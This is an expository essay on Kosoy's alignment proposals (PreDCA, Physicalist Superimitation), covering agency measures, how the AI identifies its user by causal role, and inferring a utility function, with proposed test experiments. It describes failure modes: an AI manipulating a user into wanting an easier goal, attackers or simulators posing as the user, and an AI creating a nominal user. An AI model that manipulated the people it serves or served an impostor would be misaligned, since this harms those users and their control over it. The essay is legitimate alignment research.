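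The experiments used a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. A device chooses its next move from its last move and what it is facing, so there are 24 possible situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rule tables. In the reported results, some paths fit an agent better and others fit a device better. A system could also change goals and still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

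Oddly, their formulas can give very different results for two paths that both reach the goal by a shortest route. Suppose the system travels ten steps in a straight line to the red balloon. Counting only that goal, the agent explanation gives the path a probability of 1/44 and the device explanation gives it 1/880, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 95%. Now suppose the system reaches the balloon by a ten-step staircase, alternating right and up. For nine of those steps, two moves were equally good, so the agent explanation gives the path a probability of only 1/22,528. Two simple rules predict the whole staircase, and the device explanation gives it 1/3,136. The probability that the system is an agent drops to about 12%.

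Kosoy's measures would give both routes the same score for the goal of reaching that balloon as soon as possible, because they measure how hard it is to do as well as the system did, not how hard it is to predict every move. The experiment on agents and devices therefore tests a different definition, although both definitions compare the complexity of a goal with that of the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues also ran into the problem of short planners. If only description length counts, someone can always describe an agent as a device by adding a general planning program, which increases the length by a fixed amount. Counting computing time penalises this description further, but their agent explanations aren't penalised for planning time, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length to compensate. A version of ADAM that counts computing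 time could make the same mistake if it penalised rival policies for time but not the search for a goal.

### Causes and predictions

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test in *Discovering Agents*. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), they count a system as an agent if the system would change its policy on learning that its actions affect the world differently. Suppose an electrician reverses a heater's wiring so that "on" cools the room. A person who learns of the change will stop turning the heater on when they are cold, but a simple thermostat cannot learn of it and will keep turning the heater on. This test requires the experimenter to intervene, whereas Kosoy's measures compare a given policy with others.

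In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the causal definition gives only a yes or no answer and needs someone to label the parts of the system by hand. Their own measure is a numerical score of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, minus how well random guessing would do.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the two scores are about 0.28 and 1. The researchers also proved that a system scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, and that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score.

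The earlier example of ten decisions shows the difference from Kosoy's approach. Suppose each decision has one correct answer and utility is the number of correct answers.

| Wrong answers out of ten | 2021 measure, uniform baseline (bits) | MacDermott and colleagues' measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

A program that gets everything wrong is as predictable as one that gets everything right, so MacDermott and colleagues give it the maximum score. They mention that a minus sign could be added to the score in such cases. ADAM would also find the pattern by trying the reversed goal, which takes a few extra bits to specify.

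### Language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities when a task requires it to combine them. It finds that most models are not fully goal-directed. If a model's separate skills imply that it could succeed 80% of the time and it succeeds only 60% of the time, the gap counts against its goal-directedness. Kosoy's measures don't adjust for ability in this way, so a weak agent that tries hard may score the same as a strong one that barely tries.

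*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, by running it ten times on each of 300 grid mazes and comparing its moves with those of an optimal policy. The model did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

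When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Someone applying ADAM could describe this as pursuing the exit with errors, or as pursuing the exit with a weaker preference for keys. The more complicated goal would have to explain enough of the model's success to justify its extra bits.

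Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because a model may fail for lack of ability or behave well for the wrong reasons. They also examined the model's internal activations and could recover a rough map of where the model and the exit were. They test how well a model pursues a goal the experimenter chose. They don't use a baseline distribution or a complexity penalty, so this isn't a test of Kosoy's definition either.

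*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this, since their probability that a system is an agent explicitly depends on the observer. Kosoy's reply would have to rest on the result that changing languages shifts scores by at most a constant. This reply works for agents whose scores are far larger than the constant, but much less well for low-scoring systems such as a thermostat.

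### An experiment that someone could run now

A tester could score every small finite-state machine and check whether the ranking makes sense. Suppose each machine receives one of two observations, "cold" or "warm", and turns a heater on or off. With n states there are (2n)²ⁿ possible machines, which gives 4 with one state, 256 with two, 46,656 with three and about 16.8 million with four. If the heater takes effect two steps later, a machine that remembers its last two actions should have an advantage, and remembering them requires exactly four states.

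The tester would write 32 goals, such as keeping the room at a certain temperature or changing it at regular intervals, and calculate how well every machine does on each. For four-state machines, this means about 540 million short simulations, which an ordinary computer can run.

The score is a version of ADAM that uses machine size in place of description complexity. Specifying a machine with n states takes 2n log₂(2n) bits, plus 2 bits to give the number of states, for a total of 4 bits for one state, 10 for two and 26 for four. Naming one of 32 goals takes 5 bits. A four-state machine scores 26 − 5 = 21 if there is a goal on which no smaller machine does as well. If some two-state machine does at least as well on every goal, the four-state machine scores at most 10 − 5 = 5. An ordinary one-state thermostat scores at most 4 − 5 = −1, so it doesn't count as an agent. Finite-state machines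 can't run a general search, the shortcut that would otherwise limit all scores to a constant.

The tester should then compare three groups:

- planners that remember their last two actions and look a few steps ahead;
- thermostats, including some with extra states that never affect their behaviour;
- random four-state machines.

The planners need to come from a separate planning program, because if the tester picked the best machine for each goal, those machines would score well by construction. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as success, such as a planner outscoring a random machine in at least 95% of pairs.

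A thermostat with useless extra states has the same policy as an ordinary one, so any difference in their scores would reveal a coding error. If random machines often score higher than the planners, the cause could be the definition or the use of machine size to measure complexity. Repeating the calculation with a small programming language and a penalty for computing time would help to distinguish these causes. If the random machines still scored higher, that would be evidence against the idea behind ADAM.

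The same data would bear on Kosoy's open questions. If her conjecture about random policies is broadly right, the average score of random machines should stay roughly level as the number of states grows, even though their complexity rises. The highest score for each size would give a first hint about finite-state agency. Results for four sizes can't settle either question, because both concern unlimited growth and allow for unknown constants. Testing larger machines would probably require sampling, since there are already ten billion with five states.

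A harder version of the test would place a machine inside a simulated room without labelling its inputs and outputs. All the published experiments start with a system whose boundary is already specified, but the protocol has to find that boundary itself. For a human, Kosoy asks whether the inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle movements, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain, and whether inner speech counts too. She hopes that combining the bridge transform with ADAM will answer this, but says she doesn't know how it would work out for humans in practice.

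## Testing whether the user can be picked out by causal role

An AI with a correct list of the agents in its universe would still have to work out which one to serve. The list could include animals, aliens, other AIs, people who died long ago and programs the AI wrote. Both versions of the protocol identify the user by causal role, meaning how an agent's choices affect the AI and how the AI's choices affect the agent.

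### Precursors and how to sort them

Kosoy defines a precursor using the theory's method for supposing that an agent follows a policy. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the universe never runs the AI's source code. This covers the earlier examples of the person who switched on the AI, the cat near the power cable and the distant aliens, however unlikely they were to prevent the AI from running.

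The definition can fail if a hypothesis already states that the person creates the AI, because supposing that the person does something else then contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to examine. Kosoy suggested also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis, provided they aren't much more complicated to describe. The person would count as a precursor under a version that leaves open whether they press the button.

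Her first classification procedure had three steps:

1. If any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation whose makers want to influence the AI.
2. Otherwise, decide which precursors are human.
3. Follow an aggregate of their utility functions.

At the first step, the AI would discard a true description of its universe if distant aliens exist and could have invaded, unless aliens count as animals. The third step is very broad, since many people long dead could have prevented the AI. Kosoy soon proposed a way to single out the user.

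PreDCA's other filters are narrower. They select for agents that have a close causal connection with the AI and that fit a rough model of human cognition. One summary of the protocol adds that the user's agency score should be in the range expected of humans, to exclude superintelligent attackers with much higher scores.

### What it means for one program to affect another

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one program affects another if its output helps determine whether the universe runs the other program, or on what input. Suppose a person answers yes or no in front of the AI's camera. If the person says yes, the universe runs the AI's code on a history that includes the yes. The AI affects the person in the same way when it displays words that the person sees on a screen.

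To calculate this, Kosoy proposed applying Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform twice. The AI takes the part of the first result that concerns one program, treats it as the physical state, and applies the transform again to find what that part depends on. In the example, the record contains either "the AI saw yes" or "the AI saw no", depending on the person's answer. Kosoy wasn't sure which of two ways of constructing the record was correct.

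The liberal transform always allows that the universe runs the AI on both inputs, whatever the person answers, so the record could be the same either way. If the AI has complete Knightian uncertainty about both programs' outputs, the calculation can never show that one affects the other. The conservative transform should avoid this problem. A tester could check both transforms by hand, using a program that answers yes or no and an AI that reads the answer.

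Kosoy also proposed measuring the strength of a causal connection by supposing that the AI takes a random action and calculating the mutual information between that action and what another agent observes. Mutual information is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the AI prints 0 or 1 with equal probability and a person reads the screen, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the terminal beeps for each 1 and a cat notices half the beeps, the mutual information is about 0.3 bits.

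### From the nearest agent to a tight loop

This measure can also show how long a causal loop takes, from when somebody switches on the AI until the AI has affected an agent and the agent's response has affected the AI. In Kosoy's first version, the user was roughly the precursor with the shortest loop.

The connection may be weaker in one direction, because the user can read every symbol the AI prints but a camera can't capture every nerve signal from the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggested setting a time limit within which only the user's loop should have closed, then choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

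Kosoy later changed the rule so that every agent within a limit counts as a user. Physicalist Superimitation uses the short, tight loop that exists early in the AI's history, and the AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. A program could replace the person as the user under the earlier rule by responding faster, but under the later rule it would count as a second user.

### An invented room

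The room in this example and its numbers are invented. A person presses a button to start the AI, then reads its terminal while a camera films them. A cat sits near the power cable, and a thermostat controls a heater on the same electrical circuit. A second program starts one second after the AI and exchanges messages with it.

| Candidate | Agency score (bits) | Could it have prevented the AI? | Delay of its loop with the AI |
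|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 900 | Yes, by not pressing the button | 2 seconds |
| Cat | 300 | Yes, by gnawing through the cable | 30 seconds |
| Thermostat | 2 | Yes, by overloading the circuit | 10 minutes |
| Second program | 500 | No, it started too late | 0.1 seconds |

If an agent needs a score of at least 100 bits, the thermostat doesn't count as one, although it could have prevented the AI. PreDCA's precursors are then the person and the cat. Any one of the filters selects the person, because the cat isn't human, its loop is slower, and its agency score is too low if the human range begins at, say, 700 bits.

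If Physicalist Superimitation requires the loop to close within 5 seconds, this requirement excludes the cat but not the second program, so the result depends on the agency threshold.

| Agency threshold (bits) | Precursors | PreDCA's user | Agents in a tight loop | Result in Physicalist Superimitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Person, cat | Person | Person, second program | Two users: discard the hypothesis |
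| 400 | Person | Person | Person, second program | Two users: discard the hypothesis |
| 600 | Person | Person | Person | Serve the person |
| 1,000 | None | None | None | No user: discard the hypothesis |

The threshold must be above 500 and no higher than 900. If the second program scored as high as the person, no threshold would separate them. A time limit of 1 second would exclude the person, while a limit of a minute would admit the cat at the lowest threshold.

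Also requiring the user to be a precursor would exclude the second program at every threshold. Kosoy considered this requirement necessary when she proposed the nearest-agent rule, because without it the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user. Her 2023 description doesn't list it as a separate step and instead relies on the loop existing early in the AI's history. In the invented room, one second wasn't early enough to exclude the program.

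The precursor requirement wouldn't exclude the second program if that program had started first and launched the AI, because it could then have prevented the AI from running by not launching it. Only a filter for humans or a high enough agency threshold would exclude it. This case is realistic because people often start programs through other programs.

Discarding a hypothesis can also be dangerous. Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.99 to the true description of the room and 0.01 to a false one in which the second program is the only user. If the AI discards the true description for having two users, only the false one contributes to its choice of policy, and the AI serves the second program. If the AI discards every hypothesis, all policies score the same and the specification doesn't determine what the AI should do.

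Kosoy compares the danger of another agent in the room to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist steps into a teleporter with a fly and comes out merged with it.

### Using only the user's past

PreDCA and Physicalist Superimitation both use only the goals the user had before the AI influenced them. PreDCA takes the user as they were before the AI existed. In Physicalist Superimitation, the AI uses its causal measure to find the point on the user's timeline where its influence begins.

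Suppose a user wants a clean river, and the AI can achieve a result with a utility of 6 for them. It could instead persuade them to want a clean bathtub, which it can provide perfectly, for a utility of 10. An AI that serves the user's later goals would choose persuasion, while one that serves the earlier goal would give the bathtub plan a score of 0 if it left the river dirty.

The rule doesn't remove every reason to change the user. The AI would still manipulate the user if that would help to clean the river and nothing in the user's earlier goals counted against it.

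The AI can learn more from the past than what the user did, because it models the user as a program, and a program specifies what the user would do even in situations that never arose. But many programs fit the same record of behavior. In one summary of PreDCA, the AI chooses the most agentic of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also needs a rule for choosing between equivalent programs, and Kosoy suggests that this rule would probably use description complexity.

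A reader objected that an AI can't observe the past directly and would have to reconstruct someone's earlier behaviour from evidence such as photographs and purchases, which others could destroy or fake. Someone who had written another summary replied that tampering leaves physical traces, which a capable enough AI would notice. The reader asked whether enough traces would survive if somebody blew up a lot of evidence at once, and whether anyone could put a bound on this. The reply was that an AI unable to reconstruct the past would probably lack other abilities too, and so be less dangerous. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a very capable AI can't recover information that no longer exists anywhere it can look.

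A critic also worried that acting on present people's values could permanently impose one civilisation's quirks on the future. Kosoy replied that she didn't think such lock-in was a meaningful concern. The critic took her to mean that people should pursue their current preferences, which may include humanity's long-term flourishing. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who the user is, since a user with no wish for others to develop their own values would give the AI no reason to let them.

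### Objections to the choice of user

The same critic doubted that a model of human cognition could filter out impostors. An attacker could resemble a human as closely as the model required, so the model would need to be very precise. The model also could describe only how humans compute, not their physical properties. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary. Without it, filtering out impostors depends more on the causal loop and the agency threshold.

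The critic then considered hypotheses in which the AI is inside a simulation. If the simulation's operator could make tiny changes to it and respond to the AI faster than the simulated user does, the AI might identify the operator as its user.

Kosoy answered that a simulation has to match what the AI would observe in the real world, or the evidence will rule it out. It must therefore compute the AI and the user responding to each other, so the simulator can't add delay to their loop. The critic objected that the AI doesn't know every microscopic detail, so it could miss small delays. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the user within the limit. In the invented room, slowing the person's loop from 2 seconds to 2.1 would keep it well under the limit of 5. If the simulator also came within the limit, there would be two users and the AI would discard the hypothesis, which is the right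 result because the hypothesis is false.

She was more concerned about a simulation that modelled the user too roughly for them to register as an agent. The simulator could then be the only agent that qualifies as the user. Suppose the person's score falls from 900 to 550 in a rough simulation, while the threshold is 600. Lowering the threshold to 550 would let the person qualify again, but the threshold would then be only 50 bits above the second program's score. Kosoy suggested that the theory might need a definition of a "coarse grained agent", or that any such agent might turn out to be an ordinary agent with similar goals, but she left the question open.

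Another objection concerns cases where the universe reveals something about a program without running it. The critic imagined a program that simulates a person in a room with a computer. The computer searches for a contradiction in some mathematical theory and gives the person an electric shock if it finds one. The program's only output is whether the person screams. Suppose a second program searches for a proof that the theory is consistent, and exactly one of the two searches will succeed. Running the second program then reveals whether the person would have screamed. The question is whether the universe has thereby run the person.

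Kosoy answered no, because a real or simulated person produces many other outputs along the way, and the search for a consistency proof doesn't determine those. By the same reasoning, a device that predicts one of the user's answers isn't the user, though a program that matches an uploaded human on every input counts as that human. A test could include both, to check that the program being tested accepts the full copy and rejects the device.

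### What a simulated world could test

Nobody appears to have implemented either procedure. No later post that links to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as of April 2026 has a title that suggests an implementation. A defender of Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents wrote in a discussion of the test that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists every agent in an environment.

If a tester supplies the list of agents in a simulated room, with their boundaries and scores, the program doesn't need that algorithm. It only has to calculate which agents are precursors and how quickly each loop closes.

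The most informative rooms would break one assumption at a time:

- the user sits next door and communicates through a slow connection;
- a colleague reads the same screen;
- another program passes messages between the user and the AI;
- the AI creates a new agent during its first second.

The tester should set the thresholds on one group of rooms and then use them unchanged on new ones. Otherwise, they could always make the procedure pass by moving a threshold, as the invented room shows. They should also report cases where the program picks the wrong user separately from cases where it discards a hypothesis. If the program serves the colleague despite having a correct list of agents, the causal criterion is at fault. If it discards every room with a colleague in it, it is following the specification but would be of little use in an office.

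Even if the program succeeded with a supplied list of agents, that would not test the agency measure. A harder experiment could keep the same rooms and right answers but remove the labels, so that the program has to find the agents itself.

### What nobody can test on people yet

Real people don't come with the predefined boundary that a programmer gives a simulated person. Kosoy's 2023 article adds a further problem, which is that an AI receiving signals from sensors on someone's muscles might learn to treat the sensors, instead of the muscles, as the edge of the person. The two boundaries agree as long as the sensors work. If the sensors fail, the AI could identify an agent whose actions are whatever the faulty sensors report.

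Nobody knows whether a human brain would pass the agency threshold, because no one has calculated a human's score, and the score could depend on where the boundary around the brain is drawn. A threshold set from simulated people might therefore exclude real people or include animals such as cats. Requiring the user's score to fall in the normal human range doesn't help until somebody has measured that range.

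A human mind might also consist of several agents with different goals, as some people think. Kosoy accepts that the framework may need to be extended if they are right, but she thinks the agents may cooperate well enough to behave as one, which would make an extension unnecessary. She prefers to start with the simplest model, one agent per person, and change it only if it proves inadequate. But if two parts of one brain each passed the threshold, both would be in a tight loop with the AI. The AI would then count two users and discard the hypothesis, even if only one person were present.

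## Testing whether the user's utility function can be recovered

An AI that had found the right user and could predict what they would do in every situation still wouldn't know what they want. Someone who walks to work in the rain may like rain, want the exercise, or not know about the bus. Any behavior can also be explained by saying that the person wants to do exactly what they do. For any policy, a utility function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else makes that policy optimal. An AI that adopted this function would copy the user, including their mistakes.

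### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone cannot determine what someone wants. They model a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows this policy perfectly, so longer or more accurate observation wouldn't help.

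The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Someone who practises the piano every evening may therefore love it, or may hate it and plan so badly that they always do what they hate.

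A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the largest possible regret is 10, the AI can't guarantee that its regret will be less than 5.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of two milder problems. First, doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the best policy, but it doesn't change the person's preferences either. Second, behaviour in a single environment may reveal too little about the reward function, but an observer can learn more by watching an optimal agent in many environments. This doesn't necessarily help with an irrational agent, because its errors may persist in all of them.

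### Why simplicity isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three useless pairs are also only slightly longer than the policy:

- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
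- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward for whatever the policy does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a penalty for whatever the policy does.

Suppose the policy takes 600 bits to describe, and converting a pair into the policy or the policy into a useless pair takes at most 20 bits. Then every pair takes at least 580 bits to describe, and the useless ones take at most 620, so the correct pair can be at most 40 bits shorter than a useless one.

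Simplicity also can't distinguish the correct pair of planner and reward function from its opposite, because negating both adds a few bits to the description and leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a person who wants money and is fairly good at getting it can be redescribed as a person who wants poverty and is fairly bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the correct pair is much longer than the useless ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods. That effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A description of what someone "really" wants therefore contains information about whoever is judging that isn't in the policy. This part of the argument is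 an informal conjecture, but the problem with minus signs doesn't depend on it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it can't learn from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

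### How PreDCA weighs utility functions

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the AI can infer a utility function from a policy, provided that the policy is sufficiently agentic. Her idea is to compare the complexity of a goal with the difficulty of achieving it as well as the user does. PreDCA gives each utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well on U as the user's),

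where K(U) is the description complexity of U. Taking logarithms gives a score in bits, which is the 2021 agency measure for that goal minus K(U).

Suppose a user makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by following a policy that takes 600 bits to describe. A plain utility function, such as one that values health and money, takes 50 bits. A fraction 2⁻³⁰⁰ of baseline policies do as well on it as the user. A contrived function that rewards doing exactly what the user does takes about 600 bits because it has to include the policy.

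With a uniform baseline, only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches the user on every decision. The contrived function scores 1,000 − 600 = 400 and the plain one scores 300 − 50 = 250, so the wrong function wins by 150 bits. With a baseline that favours simple policies, the user's policy has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the contrived function scores 600 − 600 = 0. The plain one still scores 250, and wins, if its fraction is still 2⁻³⁰⁰. The table adds three other candidates from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

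| Utility function | Length (bits) | Score, uniform baseline | Score, simple policies favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Plain, reversed | about 50 | about −50 | about −50 |
| Everything equally good | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Contrived | about 600 | 400 | about 0 |
| Contrived, reversed | about 600 | about −600 | about −600 |

The reversed functions do badly because nearly every policy is better than the user's at maximizing them. Kosoy's formula can reject them because it assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This is a modest version of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They say that some such assumption is necessary, so her reply doesn't refute their theorem.

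A pair of planner and reward function also has to reproduce all 600 bits of the policy, including every error. Kosoy's formula measures only how hard it is to do as well as the user, so the plain function can score highest without explaining why the user sometimes failed.

One reader of a summary of PreDCA noticed the problem with a uniform baseline. If a person takes more actions than there are bits in the shortest description of their brain, the AI seems bound to conclude that they want to do whatever an exact copy of that brain would do. This condition is easy to meet, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history, and 40 yes-or-no observations allow about a trillion histories.

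More evidence makes the error worse. If the plain function keeps gaining 0.3 bits per decision and the policy stays at 600 bits, the contrived function scores higher from 786 decisions onward. By 2,000 decisions, it scores 1,400 and the plain function scores 550. The objection doesn't apply to a baseline that favours simple policies.

However, keeping the fraction at 2⁻³⁰⁰ is a generous assumption, because a short program could search for the best policy for the plain function. If the search procedure takes 100 bits, the whole program takes about 150, so its baseline probability is about 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the plain function scores at most about 100. The plain function still scores higher than the contrived one, but its lead over other short functions that might be wrong is smaller. Penalizing computing time, as Kosoy intends, would make slow searches less probable.

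### Mistaking a limit for a preference

The contrived function is an extreme case. A more likely error is a utility function that is mostly right but treats one of the user's limitations as something they want. One introduction to PreDCA suggests that favoring simpler functions will prevent this, because a function that includes a person's biases should be more complex than one that doesn't. But the function with the biases may fit the person's behavior well enough to outweigh its extra complexity.

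Suppose a user passes 30 junctions, each with a path to a large prize and a path to a small one. They always want the large prize but can plan only three steps ahead. They take the large prize at the 21 junctions where it is within three steps, and the small one at the nine where it is farther away.

Suppose the function "large prizes are better" takes 5 bits to describe, and "large prizes are better, but not worth more than three steps" takes 10. With a uniform baseline, about 2% of policies choose at least 21 large prizes, so the first function scores 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. The second fits all 30 choices, so it scores 30 − 10 = 20. The AI concludes that the user dislikes long walks, and it leaves behind the same nine large prizes that the user did.

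More varied evidence can still favor an incorrect function. Suppose the user would also pass 30 similar junctions with signposts showing where the large prizes are, and would take every large prize. Both functions now fit 51 of the 60 choices, so the correct one scores higher because it is 5 bits shorter. But a third function, on which long walks are worthwhile only if there is a signpost, fits all 60. If it is 15 bits long, it scores 60 − 15 = 45, compared with 21 for the correct function.

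Favouring simple policies removes the third function's lead, because its rule is about as short as the policy it describes. But "always take the large prize" is also a short rule, so the correct function scores about 0 too. The example is too easy for the formula to work, so a fair test needs a world in which no short, fast rule does well.

Inverse reinforcement learning often handles mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This can explain occasional mistakes but not ones that someone makes most of the time. If a smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes on 90% of days, fitting the model gives buying them a value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than not buying them.

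Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. In the example with prizes, a program that allowed for limited planning could find the right answer, and the signposts would confirm it. The program would succeed because someone had specified which kind of mistake to check for.

### A conjecture that readers refuted

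Kosoy also tried to state precisely when a policy determines a utility function. She considered an ideal agent like AIXI with a known prior, and conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, the functions are locally equivalent. This means that near every possible infinite history, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Two histories are near each other if they agree for long enough at the start.

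A reader first asked whether squaring a utility function would be a counterexample, since the best outcome stays the best. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because squaring changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 beats an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. After squaring, the gamble is still worth 0.5, but the guaranteed option is worth only 0.36. So an agent's choices between gambles would reveal which function it had.

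The reader's second question was about changing the utility function in a place the policy never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture. Suppose the agent can start with A or B and chooses A. A second utility function could match the first after A but assign 0 to everything after B. Choosing A is still optimal, even though the two functions differ after B.

She suggested four possible repairs:

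- let utility depend only on observations, not on actions;
- use only instrumental reward functions, a narrower class from her earlier work;
- compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce, which might not be enough for superimitation;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it wouldn't take, which may be hard to extend to imperfect agents.

Another commenter under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* then found a counterexample to the first repair. An agent has two actions and two possible observations, and its utility depends only on k, the number of times it sees the first observation before seeing the second. The commenter compared two utility functions that increase with k, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, and constructed a prior under which always taking the first action is optimal for both. At k = 1, 2 and 3, the first function falls short of the maximum by 1/2,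 1/4 and 1/8, and the second by 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27. The ratios of the first set of shortfalls to the second are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, so no single factor converts one set into the other.

The policy in this counterexample is very simple and has a low agency score, but Kosoy was mainly interested in policies with an infinite score. The commenter suspected that those policies would have the same problem but said a concrete example would be hard to find. Kosoy has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form and noted that other versions might be true.

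A reader tried to correct another claim in the article, thinking they had found a computable utility function with a sudden jump. Kosoy pointed out that a program has to stop after reading finitely many symbols, so it can't respond to a difference that appears only later. The reader agreed, then proved Kosoy's original claim.

These exchanges are a successful test by proof, which required no software or model of a human. The readers showed that even a perfect agent's policy can leave its utility function partly undetermined.

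### What the user's choices leave open

A repaired conjecture could still allow different multipliers in different parts of the future. Suppose a farmer learns at the start of each year whether it will be wet or dry, and can't affect which. Doubling all the utilities in dry years doesn't change the farmer's best choices, because the farmer never has to trade a dry year against a wet one. An AI that can build a reservoir may have to make that trade.

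Beliefs create a similar ambiguity. A farmer who will pay up to 1 for flood insurance may think a flood has a 1% chance of happening and would cost them 100, or a 2% chance and would cost them 50. Kosoy notes that when the prior is also unknown, some changes to the prior and the utility function cancel out, so she suggests trying to recover only their product.

The product is enough if the AI starts from the farmer's beliefs, but not if it uses its own probabilities. Suppose the AI is sure that the chance of a flood is 2%. The expected loss is then 2 on the first interpretation and 1 on the second, so a barrier that costs 1.5 is worth building only on the first. If the AI starts from the farmer's beliefs and finds evidence that roughly doubles the chance of a flood, the expected loss is about 2 on both interpretations. The basic version of Physicalist Superimitation uses the AI's own probabilities,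 so it needs the utility function itself.

The AI may also have abilities that the user never could. A person who checks a river before deciding whether to clean it behaves the same whether they want the river to be clean or only want to see a clean river. An AI could satisfy the second desire by putting up a painted screen. Knowing the person's whole policy helps, because someone who wants the river to be clean would take down the screen if they found out about it. But the inference has to give proper weight to situations that have never happened.

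Kosoy hasn't settled what kind of utility function the AI should look for. It could treat the user as a physicalist agent, whose goals concern which computations the universe runs, or as a cartesian agent, whose goals concern their own actions and observations. If the user is treated as cartesian, the AI might need a different theory that gives the user the privileged position, which Kosoy has only sketched, or a way to translate the user's goals into physicalist ones. With the original definitions, the monotonicity principle would also restrict that translation. A tester should try both kinds of function, since a program that searches only the wrong kind will fail even if its formula is good.

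### Improving on an imperfect user

Superimitation requires the AI to pursue the user's goals better than the user does. Kosoy presumes that the AI can infer those goals exactly only in the limit where the user is a perfect agent. But the AI could not improve on a perfect agent, and if the user is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals may cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning.

For example, suppose a user faces 100 equally important decisions and gets 70 right. If the AI perfectly optimises an inferred function that recommends the wrong choice in 20 cases, it gets 80 right and helps. If the function is wrong in 40 cases, the AI gets 60 right and the user would have done better alone. A more capable user who gets 95 right may be easier to understand, but the AI then helps only if the inferred function is wrong in at most four cases.

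Kosoy considers two ways to give the AI an advantage through extra actions and observations. In the first, each of the AI's actions and observations corresponds to one of the user's, and the AI applies the user's utility function to its own experience. This could go badly, because a person enjoying themselves is very different from an AI having the apparent experience of that person. In the second, the AI and the user act side by side, and the AI sees everything the user sees and does. Kosoy worries that this would amount to an experience machine, which gives people pleasant experiences instead of the things they want. It also isn't clear how anyone would build an AI that observes so much.

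She prefers the option of extra computing power, and suggests studying a limit in which both the user and the AI can eventually run every calculation, but the AI can do so sooner. The user's policy becomes perfect in the limit, so the AI might be able to identify the user's goal, while at any earlier stage the AI is still ahead of the user. This is only an outline of a theorem, and nobody has shown that the inferred goal becomes accurate while the AI still has a useful lead.

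### An experiment with a limited planner

A tester could look for that useful lead in a small simulated world. Suppose the world has ten places, each with four randomly chosen moves. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that choose a move according to the current place. If each place either gives a reward or doesn't, there are 1,024 utility functions. Scoring every policy on every function takes about a billion short calculations, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

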